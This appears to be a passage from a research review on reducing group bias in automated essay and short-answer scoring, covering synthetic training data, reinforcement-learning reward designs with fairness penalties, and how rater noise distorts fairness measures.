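BRIDGE reduced amplification on four questions and slightly increased it on another, the fourth in the table. The largest change in accuracy on any question was a rise of 0.21 percentage points, and QWK never changed by more than 0.0024.

Most of the reductions are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so a single retrained model could easily show more amplification than before. The average over ten runs is more precise. If we treat the runs as independent, the reduction is about three standard errors on question 1, two on question 5, and less than two on questions 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for questions 1 and 5. The averages and standard deviations alone would not give a p-value that low for question 5, although a test that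 paired runs by random seed might.

The evidence is stronger when all five questions are combined. The average reduction is 0.52 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.16, and BRIDGE's advantage over copying is just as clear. Its advantage over real answers (0.23 points, with a standard error of 0.16) could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute this advantage to synthetic answers separating language from content more cleanly than real ones do, but the advantage would first need to be confirmed on more questions.

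If a shortage of high-scoring answers by English learners causes the amplification, adding real ones should reduce it. Doing so cut average amplification by only 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.18, and more than half of the amplification remained even with BRIDGE. The shortage may be part of the cause, but 20 extra answers per question did not eliminate the amplification.

This measure can also improve when the model makes new errors, because amplification falls if the model gives English learners more false highs (top scores for answers that don't deserve them). BRIDGE could cause this, since every synthetic answer combines English learners' language with a top score. Wang and colleagues do not report false highs and false lows separately, and overall accuracy would not show which had changed. On question 5, the 0.85-point reduction corresponds to roughly 38 of about 4,500 English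 learners in a test set of 30,000 students.

The researchers could also test whether the style matters by adding the 20 high-scoring answers from other students without rewriting them. If amplification fell by as much as with the rewritten answers, the benefit would come from having more good answers of any kind.

### When content and language cannot be separated

BRIDGE assumes that an answer's content determines its score and that its language only reflects the writer's group. As evidence, Wang and colleagues report that BERT's representations distinguish English learners from other students even among answers with equal human scores. They reason that equal scores mean equal content on average, so the remaining difference must be one of style. But large samples average out only random differences. If English learners more often leave out a detail that the rubric doesn't require, the difference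 in content is systematic, and a classifier could detect it.

Rewriting can also change what an answer claims. Suppose the rubric for the spoon question awards a 2 only to students who explain that both spoons are at the same temperature. One student writes, "The metal only feels colder, because it takes heat from your hand faster, but both spoons are at room temperature." A simplified version, "Metal spoon is more cold because it take heat from hand fast," keeps the mechanism but contradicts the point about temperature. Human raters would probably give it a 1, but it would enter the training data with the original's score of 2.

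The discriminator does not detect this, because it only classifies answers as real or generated. Wolfe and Barber (2026), in *Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation*, found that realism and quality do not always go together. For Pearson, a testing company, they had a language model imitate each of 96 ninth-grade essays three times, with a different method each time. Expert raters then scored the real and simulated essays together and judged which were real.

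| Essays | Agreement with the original essay's score (QWK) | Share that experts took for real |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.75 | 74% |
| Model takes notes on one real essay to predict another | 0.74 | 75% |
| Model rewrites a real essay sentence by sentence | 0.68 | 26% |
| Model sees 24 real essays beside failed imitations | 0.58 | 82% |

The method in the last row fooled the experts most often but preserved the intended score least well. For essays meant to earn the top score, experts agreed with that score for only 29% of these imitations, compared with 92% of the real essays. The same weakness would matter a great deal in BRIDGE, which produces only answers meant to earn the top score. Having human raters score the synthetic answers would be a simple safeguard, since there are only 20 per question.

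Separating content from language fails more completely when the test is also meant to measure language. On the Texas test, for example, an essay that combines a strong writer's ideas with a weaker writer's grammar deserves a high score for Ideas and a lower one for Conventions. Labelling it excellent on both would teach the model to ignore the rubric. Wang and colleagues accept that their assumption may not hold on such tests, and they have not tried BRIDGE on long essays.

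### Training on a stereotype

A language model asked to write like a certain kind of student may produce a caricature. *SWIM* (Do, Kontak and Sachan, 2026) measured this for weak writers in general. It compared real essays by students in grades 7 to 10 with essays that language models were asked to write to earn given scores on traits such as content, organisation and grammar. The table covers essays with low target scores. One set came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was given written descriptions of strong and weak writing, and the other from a smaller model trained on real scored essays.

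| Low-scoring essays | Real | Claude, from instructions | Model trained on real essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors per 100 words | 4.22 | 6.31 | 1.01 |
| Capitalisation errors per 100 words | 0.65 | 12.57 | 0.00 |
| Grammatical errors per 100 words | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.16 |
| Clauses per sentence | 3.15 | 1.52 | 3.51 |

Claude made about the right number of grammatical errors, but it misplaced far too many capitals and wrote in very simple sentences. Real weak writers used long sentences with several clauses. The trained model also wrote long sentences like these but made too few mistakes.

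A scorer trained on such caricatures might learn to overlook the wrong features. The English learners whose scores rose under Fan and Yun's contrastive method wrote unusually long sentences, so synthetic essays made of short, simple sentences would not help a model score their writing. BRIDGE is less exposed to this risk because GPT-4o works from a real English learner's answer each time. However, most of those answers must come from lower-scoring students, since so few English learners earn a 2. The synthetic answers therefore combine top-scoring content with a weaker student's English. Few real students may write that way, because English learners who earn a 2 may well write more fluently than those who do not.

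A developer can also train the generator to make realistic mistakes. In *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, Nguyen (2026) trained a language model on three collections of essays by English learners, with each error and its correction tagged. The model learned to write tagged essays, and a program then removed the tags but kept the errors. For comparison, Nguyen trained another generator on the same essays without tags. With larger synthetic sets, BERT scorers trained on essays from the tagged method did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. With only 50 to 200 synthetic essays, the results were mixed. The synthetic essays still generally contained fewer errors than real ones.

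This approach is of limited use when data are scarce. Each generator learned from all the real training essays in its collection, even when the scorer received only 50 synthetic ones. A programme with seven strong essays by English learners could not train a generator in this way, though it might use one trained on another collection. The experiment also included only English learners, so it does not show whether the method narrows differences between them and other students.

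### Essays written for racial and ethnic groups

*On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026), a study from ETS, directly examined how language models represent racial and ethnic groups. The researchers used 12,875 essays on seven topics from the PERSUADE collection, 10,875 for training and 2,000 for testing. Each request gave GPT-4 or GPT-4o five essays that had the same human score and were written by students of one racial or ethnic group. The researchers did not name the group, so the model had to infer it and then write up to three new essays in the same style and at the same level. The 4,800 requests to each model produced about 5,000 usable essays from GPT-4 and 5,500 from GPT-4o.

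GPT-4 and GPT-4o each inferred the students' group correctly for about a third of the essays they generated. GPT-4 most often answered "Asian" and GPT-4o most often "White", regardless of which group had written the examples or what score the examples had received. GPT-4 was correct for 57% of the essays based on Asian students' work, but for only 23% of those based on Black students' work.

However, the guesses were better than chance. If a model spread its guesses the same way for every group, its success rates for the five groups would add up to 100%. They add up to about 156% for GPT-4 and 161% for GPT-4o, so both models detected some differences between the groups, but only weakly.

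Badola and colleagues then trained a small DeBERTa model on the real essays, either alone or with synthetic essays for every group except White students. They kept essays with right guesses separate from those with wrong guesses. The SMDs compare machine scores with human scores.

| Synthetic essays added | Number | QWK | SMD, all students | SMDs of the five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.826 | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.18 |
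| GPT-4, group guessed correctly | 1,249 | 0.826 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| GPT-4, group guessed wrongly | 2,764 | 0.829 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, group guessed correctly | 1,182 | 0.825 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, group guessed wrongly | 3,035 | 0.833 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

The original model was too generous to all five groups by similar amounts, and the synthetic essays corrected that shared error. Every group's SMD fell from above the customary limit of 0.10 to below it, and Badola and colleagues conclude that the essays can help to mitigate bias. But subtracting one constant from every student's score would have achieved much the same. The gap between the most and least favoured groups was 0.03 before the essays were added and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards. White students' SMD also fell, from 0.15 to between −0.01 and 0.08, although the researchers had added no essays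 for them.

The synthetic essays may not have caused the improvement. The report gives only one result per training set and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The researchers also chose the best version of each model using the same 2,000 essays on which they report results. Only 98 of those essays came from Asian students, so that group's SMD has a standard error of about 0.06.

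Essays based on wrong guesses worked at least as well as those based on right ones, which suggests that the benefit did not come from imitating the group accurately. But there were more than twice as many essays based on wrong guesses, so the difference in number could also explain the result. GPT-4's essays for Black students were also shorter than the real training essays, averaging about 260 words compared with 366, and had higher average scores because the researchers requested equal numbers at each score from 1 to 6.

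### Real essays with machine scores

A programme with plenty of unscored essays by English learners can have a language model score them instead of using invented text. North and Ormerod (2025), in *Cyborg Data*, tested this on PERSUADE. They trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on a tenth of the 15,594 human-scored training essays and had it score the rest. They then trained smaller models on the combined set. For ELECTRA, a compact model related to BERT, QWK was 0.658 with the human-scored tenth alone, 0.809 with the machine-scored essays added, and 0.813 with human scores for every essay.

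Any bias in the larger model's scores becomes part of the smaller model's target. North and Ormerod report that Llama scored essays lower than human raters did, and that the difference was larger for students who already tend to receive low scores, including English learners. Their averages support only the first claim. In the human scores, native speakers averaged 0.68 points more than English learners. The gap was 0.58 points when nine-tenths of the scores came from Llama, and ranged from 0.64 to 0.70 with smaller shares of machine scores. Llama therefore scored both groups somewhat lower than human raters did, but did not consistently widen the gap between them.

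These figures describe the scores used for training, and North and Ormerod do not report how the smaller models' errors differed between groups of students. To correct errors in the overall average, they suggest using a regression model and adjusting its output on separate human-scored essays until its average matches the raters'. This would barely change any difference between English learners and other students.

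## Reinforcement learning with a fairness term in the reward

The training methods described so far adjust a model using a formula for its error, which must change smoothly as the model's parameters change. Measures based on finished grades, such as QWK, do not change smoothly, because a grade stays at 3 until it jumps to 4. Reinforcement learning can still use these measures. The model assigns grades, a separate calculation turns them into a reward, and training makes grades with higher rewards more likely. The reward can include a penalty for unequal errors between groups. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* proposes using reinforcement learning to reduce subgroup bias but does not specify a reward.

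### Scoring as a one-step decision

Reinforcement learning often deals with long sequences of decisions, such as the moves in a game, but scoring needs only one decision per response. The response is the input, the grade is the action, and agreement with the human score is the reward. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit.

Let π(a|x) be the probability that the model gives grade a to response x, and let r be the reward for doing so. The average reward is

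$$J(\theta)=E_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,r(a,x)\Big]$$

Only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters, θ. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

$$\nabla J = E\big[\,r(a,x)\,\nabla\log \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big]$$

where the average is now over responses and over grades drawn from the model's own probabilities. Training can therefore draw a grade, calculate its reward and make this change, called a policy-gradient update:

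$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$$

Here η sets the step size and b is the average reward the model currently receives on that response. Subtracting b doesn't change the average update, but it makes individual updates vary less.

Suppose raters graded an essay 4 and the reward is minus the squared error. The model's average reward on this essay is −1.3:

| Grade | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average |
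|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −4 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | +1.3 |

Over many draws, the updates move probability away from 2, mostly to 4 and a little to 3. Once the average reward rises above −1, the reward for a 3 is below average, so 3 starts to lose probability too.

The update needs the gradient of the grade's probability but not of the reward, so the reward can be any number a developer can calculate from the grades, such as QWK for a batch of essays or the gap between two groups' average errors.

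This advantage is limited. If the reward depends on one essay at a time and there are only six grades, the developer can calculate the sum in the first formula exactly and maximise it by ordinary gradient training. A regression model's average error in each group also changes smoothly with the model's parameters, which is why Yao and colleagues could put a group penalty directly into a regression. Reinforcement learning is most useful for a language model that writes its reasoning or feedback before giving a grade, because there are too many possible texts to sum over.

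### Rewards for agreement with human raters

Researchers have used reinforcement learning in essay scoring mainly to improve accuracy. In an early example, *Automatic Essay Scoring Incorporating Rating Schema via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wei et al., 2018) used QWK to guide training.

In *Autoregressive Multi-trait Essay Scoring via Reinforcement Learning with Scoring-aware Multiple Rewards*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes a score for each trait of an essay, such as content or organisation. One reward was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures how well machine and human scores agree over a set of essays. Every essay in a batch with a QWK of 0.7 therefore receives a reward of 0.7, even if the model scored that essay badly. To give each essay its own reward, they added a second QWK that compares machine and human scores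 across the traits of a single essay. They also penalised the model for large errors and for moving too far from a frozen copy of itself, so that it would keep writing its scores in the right format.

Used alone, the QWK reward lowered the smaller model's average QWK from 0.695 to 0.691. A reward based only on the size of errors raised it to 0.696, and combining the two raised it to 0.699. One trait, style, fell from 0.735 to 0.726 under the combination. Only one of the eight essay tasks has scores for style, and Do and colleagues suggest that more common traits outweighed it within each batch. A small group of students could be outweighed in the same way.

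Li and Pan (2025), in *CEAES*, trained one model to predict a score and write feedback. They had noticed that it pulled both high and low scores towards the middle. Their reward for scoring therefore encourages higher scores for strong essays whose feedback resembles typical feedback on strong essays, and lower scores for weak essays in the same way. As they define it, the reward for a strong essay is

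$$1-(s-\hat s)$$

where s is the true score and ŝ the predicted one. The reward keeps rising when the prediction is too high. If the true score is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a correct prediction earns 1.0 and a prediction of 0.9 earns 1.1. Li and Pan also train the model on squared error, which limits the effect.

The most recent of these systems is RLAES, which Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, built on a 9-billion-parameter language model. The model writes feedback and then a score. For each essay it produces eight such answers, and each answer earns

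$$r=-\frac{|s-\hat s|}{0.1\,M}+r_{\text{feedback}}$$

where M is the length of the score scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, an error of one point costs 2. The feedback reward, between 0 and 1, is the share of yes-or-no quality checks that the feedback passes according to another language model. To save time, the researchers calculated it in only about 5% of training steps.

| Study | QWK without reinforcement learning | QWK with it |
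|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues, smaller model | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| Do and colleagues, larger model | 0.702 | 0.705 |
| Li and Pan | 0.806 | 0.821 |
| Jin and colleagues | 0.784 | 0.803 |

The rows cannot be compared with one another because Do and colleagues average over traits and the others use overall scores. In the last row, the model without reinforcement learning also wrote no feedback, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

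None of the three studies measured scoring error by subgroup. All three relied mainly on ASAP, an older collection of 12,978 essays whose public files do not record the writers' backgrounds. Do and colleagues also used a collection written entirely by English learners, on which average QWK rose from 0.628 to 0.633. That collection has no essays by other students for comparison.

Jin and colleagues found that training can worsen qualities that the reward leaves out. When they rewarded only the score, QWK was almost the same (0.802), but the share of quality checks that the feedback passed fell from 0.62 before training to 0.45. Human judges preferred the untrained model's feedback in 89% of comparisons. The reward in all three studies also left out fairness between groups, so higher overall agreement is not evidence that fairness improved or even stayed the same.

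### A penalty that rewards new errors

The most direct way to add fairness is to subtract the gap between the groups' average errors:

$$R=-\frac1N\sum_i e_i^2-\lambda\,\big|\bar e_{\text{EL}}-\bar e_{\text{other}}\big|$$

Here e is the scoring error on an essay, N is the number of essays, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1 and the model makes these errors on eight essays:

- English learners: −1, 0, −1, 0
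- other students: 0, 0, +1, −1

The average squared error is 0.5. The average error is −0.5 for English learners and 0 for the others, so the gap is also 0.5 and the total reward is −1.0.

If the model now gives one of the correctly graded English learners a point too many, the average squared error rises to 0.625 but the gap falls to 0.25, so the reward rises to −0.875 despite the new error. If it also gives the other correctly graded learner a point too many, the gap falls to zero and the reward rises to −0.75, even though all four English learners now have the wrong grade.

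The model can also raise the reward to −0.875 by taking a point from a correctly graded student in the other group, which helps nobody.

Correcting one of the under-scored essays would give a higher reward (−0.625), but the model may be unable to identify those essays. It can still add points to essays that look like English learners' work. The penalty therefore favours a model that recognises the writer's group, which adversarial training is meant to prevent.

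A little algebra shows when a new error pays. Let n be the number of English learners' essays. As long as the English learners' average error is the lower of the two, and the change does not reverse the gap, over-scoring a correctly graded learner by e points changes the reward by

$$-\frac{e^2}{N}+\frac{\lambda e}{n}$$

This is positive whenever e is smaller than λ divided by the English learners' share of the essays, so larger errors can increase the reward when the group is smaller. With λ = 1, errors of less than two points increase the reward if the groups are equal in size. If English learners write 8.6% of the essays, the limit rises to 11.6 points, which is more than the full range of a six-point scale.

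### Rewards that avoid the problem

The next table compares several rewards on the same eight essays. Each reward combines the average squared error with a different penalty, and each cell gives the total reward.

| Penalty | Original grades | One correct learner over-scored | One correct other student under-scored | One under-scored learner corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.500 | −0.625 | −0.625 | −0.375 |
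| Gap in average error, λ = 1 | −1.000 | −0.875 | −0.875 | −0.625 |
| Gap in average error, λ = 0.4 | −0.700 | −0.725 | −0.725 | −0.475 |
| Gap in average squared error | −0.500 | −0.875 | −0.875 | −0.625 |
| Larger of the two groups' average shortfalls | −1.000 | −1.125 | −1.125 | −0.625 |

A smaller λ removes the incentive here, but English learners wrote 8.6% of the essays, so λ would have to be no more than 0.086 to keep one-point errors from increasing the reward. A half-point gap would then lower the reward by only 0.043, which would have little influence on training.

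Penalising the gap in squared error is worse. Both groups start with an average squared error of 0.5, so the penalty is zero even though the machine grades English learners more harshly. When the model corrects an English learner's grade, the two groups' squared errors become unequal and the reward falls.

The reward in the last row does better because it uses each group's own error instead of a difference between groups. A group's average shortfall is the number of points its members lose to under-scoring, divided by the number of its essays. Turning a correct grade into a wrong one can never reduce this shortfall, so it can never raise the reward. However, the reward favours higher grades when the model is unsure. If an essay is equally likely to deserve a 3 or a 4, squared error treats the two grades alike, but the shortfall penalty favours the 4. Penalising the larger of the groups' average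 absolute errors instead would remove this preference, because absolute error also counts over-scoring, but it would share the weakness of worst-group training with essays that are hard to score.

Any penalty based on group averages also needs enough students from each group in each batch. Do and colleagues used batches of four essays, so if 8.6% of essays came from English learners, about 70% of batches would contain none. RLAES uses 32 essays per step, which at that rate would include about three English learners. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average for three students has a standard error of about 0.35 points, several times the difference that the XLNet audit found. A developer could instead keep a running average of each group's errors over many batches.

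### Scaling rewards by group

A simpler design gives each essay its own reward, multiplied by a weight that depends on the writer's group. The reward for each essay is still highest when the model's score matches the human grade, and an error on one essay cannot offset an error on another.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, tested this on two text-classification tasks, neither of which used student work. One task was to identify which of 28 professions a person had from their biography. The dataset had 393,423 biographies and recorded each person's gender. The other task was to classify tweets as happy or sad. In the dataset used, most happy tweets were in African American English and most sad ones were in Standard American English, so a classifier could learn to judge mood by dialect.

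A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, multiplied by

$$W(y,g)=\frac{1}{2\,P(g\mid y)}$$

where P(g|y) is the share of group g among cases with the correct answer y. Women make up about 91% of the nurses in the data, so the weight is 5.5 for a male nurse and 0.55 for a female one. Both genders then have the same total weight within each profession.

The researchers compared three algorithms:

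- LinUCB predicts the reward for each possible answer with a linear formula and adds a bonus for answers it has little information about.
- DQN uses a neural network to predict the rewards and usually chooses the answer with the highest prediction.
- PPO adjusts the probabilities of the answers by policy gradient and limits how much each update can change them.

They also trained an ordinary supervised classifier with the same weights. For each correct answer, the gap is the difference in the classifier's accuracy between the two groups. The figure in the table combines these gaps over all answers.

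| Method | Accuracy, biographies | Gender gap | Accuracy, tweets | Dialect gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no weights | 81.0% | 16.4 | 72.3% | 38.1 |
| Supervised, weighted | 80.1% | 7.1 | 75.5% | 11.4 |
| LinUCB, scaled rewards | 74.6% | 12.2 | 75.3% | 10.4 |
| DQN, scaled rewards | 79.2% | 10.1 | 70.8% | 10.0 |
| PPO, scaled rewards | 79.2% | 8.5 | 75.4% | 14.4 |

Scaling reduced the gaps, with PPO's gender gap at 8.5 compared with 14.4 without scaling. But on the biographies, supervised training with the same weights was more accurate and more even across groups than any of the reinforcement-learning methods, and PPO took about three times as long to train. On the tweets, LinUCB had a slightly smaller gap than weighted supervised training at almost the same accuracy. These results support weighting by group more than they support reinforcement learning.

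DQN and PPO also failed to recognise two rare professions. The fairness measure cannot detect this, because a classifier that finds no members of a profession has a recognition rate of zero for both men and women. Similarly, an essay scorer that never awarded a 6 would have no gap between groups at that grade. Scaling overcorrected LinUCB, which then recognised male nurses more reliably than female ones.

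A scoring programme would need to change the reward, since ±1 penalises a one-point error as much as a four-point error. The weights could also become extreme. If English learners wrote 4% of the essays that raters graded 5, each of their essays with that grade would have a weight of 12.5, compared with 0.52 for each of the others. As in worst-group training, a few mistaken human scores could then dominate what the model learns.

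### When normalisation cancels the weights

RLAES uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), where "group" means a set of answers to the same question and not a group of students. GRPO compares the eight answers for an essay with one another by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

GRPO's normalization cancels any weight applied to a student group's rewards. If a developer multiplies the rewards for an English learner's essay by 5, their average and standard deviation also grow fivefold, so the advantage A does not change. Subtracting the average also removes any penalty that is the same for all eight answers, so adding a batch's gap between student groups to each answer's reward would have no effect.

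GRPO also learns nothing from an essay when all eight answers earn the same reward, so the essays that the model most consistently under-scores contribute least to training. Suppose the model under-scores an English learner's essay by one point 95% of the time and scores it correctly the other 5%. All eight answers will be one point too low about 66% of the time, and if the reward depends only on the score, the essay then has no effect on that update.

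Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, avoid the cancellation by applying the group weight after normalisation. They trained models that diagnose disease from medical images, so their evidence does not come from student work either. They divide each normalised reward by

$$T=\sqrt{N_g}\;\bar r_g$$

where N_g is the number of cases from the patient's group and r̄_g is the group's average reward. (They make a similar adjustment for each dataset.) Small groups and groups that the model diagnoses badly therefore have more influence. With equal average rewards, a group that supplies 8.6% of the cases would account for about 23% of the training signal.

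On one model, the largest difference in F1 (a measure of diagnostic accuracy) between demographic groups fell from 0.092 under ordinary GRPO to 0.053, and overall accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.7%. On the other, the difference fell only from 0.080 to 0.072. Adding worst-group training to GRPO instead increased the difference on both models, to 0.096 and 0.087.

The formula would need changes for scoring. Dai and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, so a badly diagnosed group has a low average reward, a small T and a large weight. RLAES's reward for the score is zero or negative. Because the method multiplies the group's T by the dataset's T, two negative values would give a positive product, and the group with larger errors would receive less weight. A reward between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the ratio of the error to the length of the scale, would avoid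 this.

Bias can also enter through the part of the reward that assesses feedback, if the model judging the feedback is less reliable on some students' essays. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness constraints into a reward model, which learns to predict rewards. This reduced demographic bias in general-purpose language models without lowering their quality. The method is less relevant to scoring, where the reward comes from human scores.

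### The evidence from education

The closest study in education, *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026), uses Open University records to predict which students are at risk, not to score their work. A reinforcement-learning agent selects 20 items from a student's record, such as assessment results and clicks on course materials, and a classifier uses them to predict whether the student will pass. As in adversarial training, a second network is trained to identify the student's gender, age, region and previous education. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the system prioritises hiding these characteristics over predicting accurately.

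The setting had almost no effect. The researchers tried two designs, each with four ways of combining the selected items. Raising the setting from 0 to 1 slightly increased the difference in error rates between groups in six of the eight cases and slightly reduced it in the other two, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The differences ranged from 0.13 to 0.18, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for the original system, which had no fairness objective.

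Hinkenhuis and colleagues think that one objective may have dominated the other, or that the training signal may have been too weak when it reached the part of the system that responds to the setting. They also used the same learning rate for every part, which they call "very likely a mistake". The failure may come from this particular design, but it still shows that a fairness objective can fail to influence training.

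Searches for research from 2025 and 2026 found no study that uses a fairness reward in scoring essays or short answers. The most informative test would compare a fairness reward with supervised training that uses the same group weights, since that simpler method did better on the biographies. Researchers could run this test on PERSUADE or ASAP 2.0. The best model to use would be one like RLAES that writes feedback before its score, because supervised training would also need examples of good feedback to imitate.

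## Testing whether a correction worked

A correction can improve one measure of fairness while making another worse. A developer who tries enough measures will usually find one that improved, so a test is convincing only if the developer decides which measures to use and how much evidence to require before seeing the results.

### Measures that conflict

Suppose that, according to human raters, 40% of English learners and 60% of other students deserve to pass. A machine that copies every human decision keeps the 20-point gap. A machine that passes 50% of each group closes the gap, but for every 100 students in each group, it must pass at least 10 undeserving English learners and fail at least 10 deserving students in the other group. A third machine fails a tenth of the deserving students and passes a tenth of the undeserving ones in both groups, so it passes 42% of English learners and 58%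 of other students, a 16-point gap.

| Machine | Pass rate, others / English learners | Deserving students who pass | Passing students who deserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters | 60% / 40% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Passes half of each group | 50% / 50% | 83% / 100% | 100% / 80% |
| Has the same error rates in both groups | 58% / 42% | 90% / 90% | 93% / 86% |

The third machine passes deserving students at the same rate in both groups, but a pass from it is weaker evidence of ability for English learners than for other students. Only the machine that makes no mistakes has equal figures for both groups in the last two columns, and even its pass rates differ between the groups.

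### Three definitions on a spoken-English test

Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, showed how such conflicts arise in automated scoring. They used 26,710 recorded answers to a test of spoken English, from 4,452 speakers divided equally among six first languages. Human raters had scored the answers from 1 to 4. For each scoring model, the researchers used the three checks now in RSMTool to measure how much of the variation in scoring error was explained by first language, both overall and among answers with equal human scores.

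The researchers began with simulated models whose fairness they knew in advance. One model added random noise to the human score and didn't use the speaker's language. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with the human ones, but it had a standardised mean difference (SMD) of −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, both outside the customary limit of 0.10. Regression had pulled its scores towards the middle of the scale, and the two groups were concentrated at opposite ends. Raters gave 41% of German speakers' answers a 4 and 63% of Japanese speakers' answers a 1 or 2. When the researchers drew a sample in which every language had the same distribution of human scores, all of this model's SMDs fell below 0.02.

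Another simulated model ignored the answers and predicted scores from the speaker's home country and test location. First language explained only 0.2% of the variation in its signed error, compared with 1.2% for a model that reproduced human scores almost perfectly. Average error alone would therefore make the model that ignored the answers look fairer. Comparing speakers with equal human scores revealed its bias, with first language explaining 20.7% of the variation.

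The researchers then compared three versions of a real scoring engine.

| Version | Correlation with human scores | Signed error explained by language | The same, at equal human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with 77 features | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| A separate model for each language | 0.72 | Not significant | 13.5% |
| One model with 34 features | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The last version omits every feature for which language explained more than 3% of the variation among answers with the same human score. Each of the two alternatives to the first model improved one measure and worsened the other. Loukina and colleagues don't consider any one definition more important in principle, but they argue that different scores for equally proficient speakers would be unacceptable in a high-stakes international test.

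The SMD can also mislead, because it can flag a group whose average error is zero. The separate models had no significant difference in average error between languages, yet German speakers had an SMD of +0.35. The study converted human and machine scores to standard-deviation units separately, as RSMTool's current subgroup report does. German speakers averaged about 0.6 points above the overall average, which is roughly 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores but 1.1 of the machine scores, because the machine scores were less spread out.

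### When the raters are biased or inconsistent

All these checks treat human scores as correct. If raters mark English learners half a point too low, a machine that copies the raters appears to have no error, while one that scores those students fairly appears to score them half a point too high. A correction fitted to those ratings would restore the raters' bias.

Hiding students' identities from raters does not rule out bias. The Hechinger Report's *A smarter robo grader* notes that raters on standardised tests do not know a student's race or gender but can make assumptions about them. A testing programme could test for bias by giving raters two versions of the same science answer, one in the student's words and one with the grammar corrected. If the rubric excludes grammar, the corrected version should not score higher.

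Inconsistency among human scorers is easier to document. Zhang, Heffernan and Lan, in *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions*, describe human scores as noisy and highly variable between scorers. Morris, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed Response Items in Math Assessment*, found in US federal test data that raters were as likely to mark the answer "1:2" correct as incorrect on one part of a question.

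Random inconsistency in human scoring averages out in a group's mean error, but it distorts comparisons between speakers with the same human score. In the spoken-English data, German speakers averaged 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29. A German speaker who received a 3 was therefore probably scored too harshly, and a Japanese speaker who received a 3 was probably scored too leniently. A machine that reported everyone's true score would look biased because it would give the German speaker a higher score than the Japanese speaker.

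This false difference is roughly the gap between the groups' averages multiplied by one minus the raters' reliability. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.66 on this test, so the multiplier is 0.34. The table shows this estimate, calculated from the published averages, beside the differences that Loukina and colleagues measured for the 77-feature model. All figures are relative to Spanish speakers.

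| First language | Gap in average human score | Difference expected from rater noise alone | Difference measured at equal human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.43 | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| Arabic | −0.18 | −0.06 | Not significant |
| Korean | −0.29 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Chinese | −0.32 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Japanese | −0.63 | −0.21 | −0.33 |

This calculation is rough because it assumes that reliability is equal in every group and that the engine measures true scores. Even so, rater noise could account for nearly all of the apparent bias except about a third of the difference for Japanese speakers. Noise may also explain the XLNet audit's result. Human scores for English learners and others differed by about 0.60 standard deviations, and agreement between raters was 0.745. If the final human score combined two ratings, its reliability would be about 0.85, and noise alone would produce an apparent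 bias of 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.10 that the audit found.

### Comparing with true scores

If two raters independently score each test response, a developer can remove random rater error from the measurement of accuracy. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates the variance of one rating's error, σ². Then

$$E\big[(M-T)^2\big]=E\big[(M-H)^2\big]-\sigma^2,\qquad \text{PRMSE}=1-\frac{E\big[(M-T)^2\big]}{\text{Var}(H)-\sigma^2}$$

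where M is the machine score, H one human rating and T the true score. PRMSE is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, the same measure used earlier to compare predictors of true scores. The formula assumes that the raters' random errors are unrelated to the machine's, which is reasonable if the machine did not see these ratings in training.

Suppose the machine's average squared error against a single rating is 0.50 for English learners and 0.40 for others. If the variance of rater error, σ², is 0.35 for English learners and 0.25 for others, the machine's average squared error against true scores is 0.15 in both groups. The machine appears less accurate for English learners only because their ratings contain more error.

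PRMSE is harder to compare between groups because it also depends on how much true scores vary. If the true-score variance is 0.50 for English learners and 0.75 for others, a mean squared error of 0.15 in both groups gives PRMSEs of 0.70 and 0.80 respectively. A programme should therefore report the squared error as well.

Even a true score contains any bias that all the raters share, so detecting that bias requires information from outside the ratings. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends analysing differential item functioning twice, first with the human scores and then with the machine scores. The analyst matches students on ability, for example by their results on the multiple-choice part of the test, and compares the groups' essay scores.

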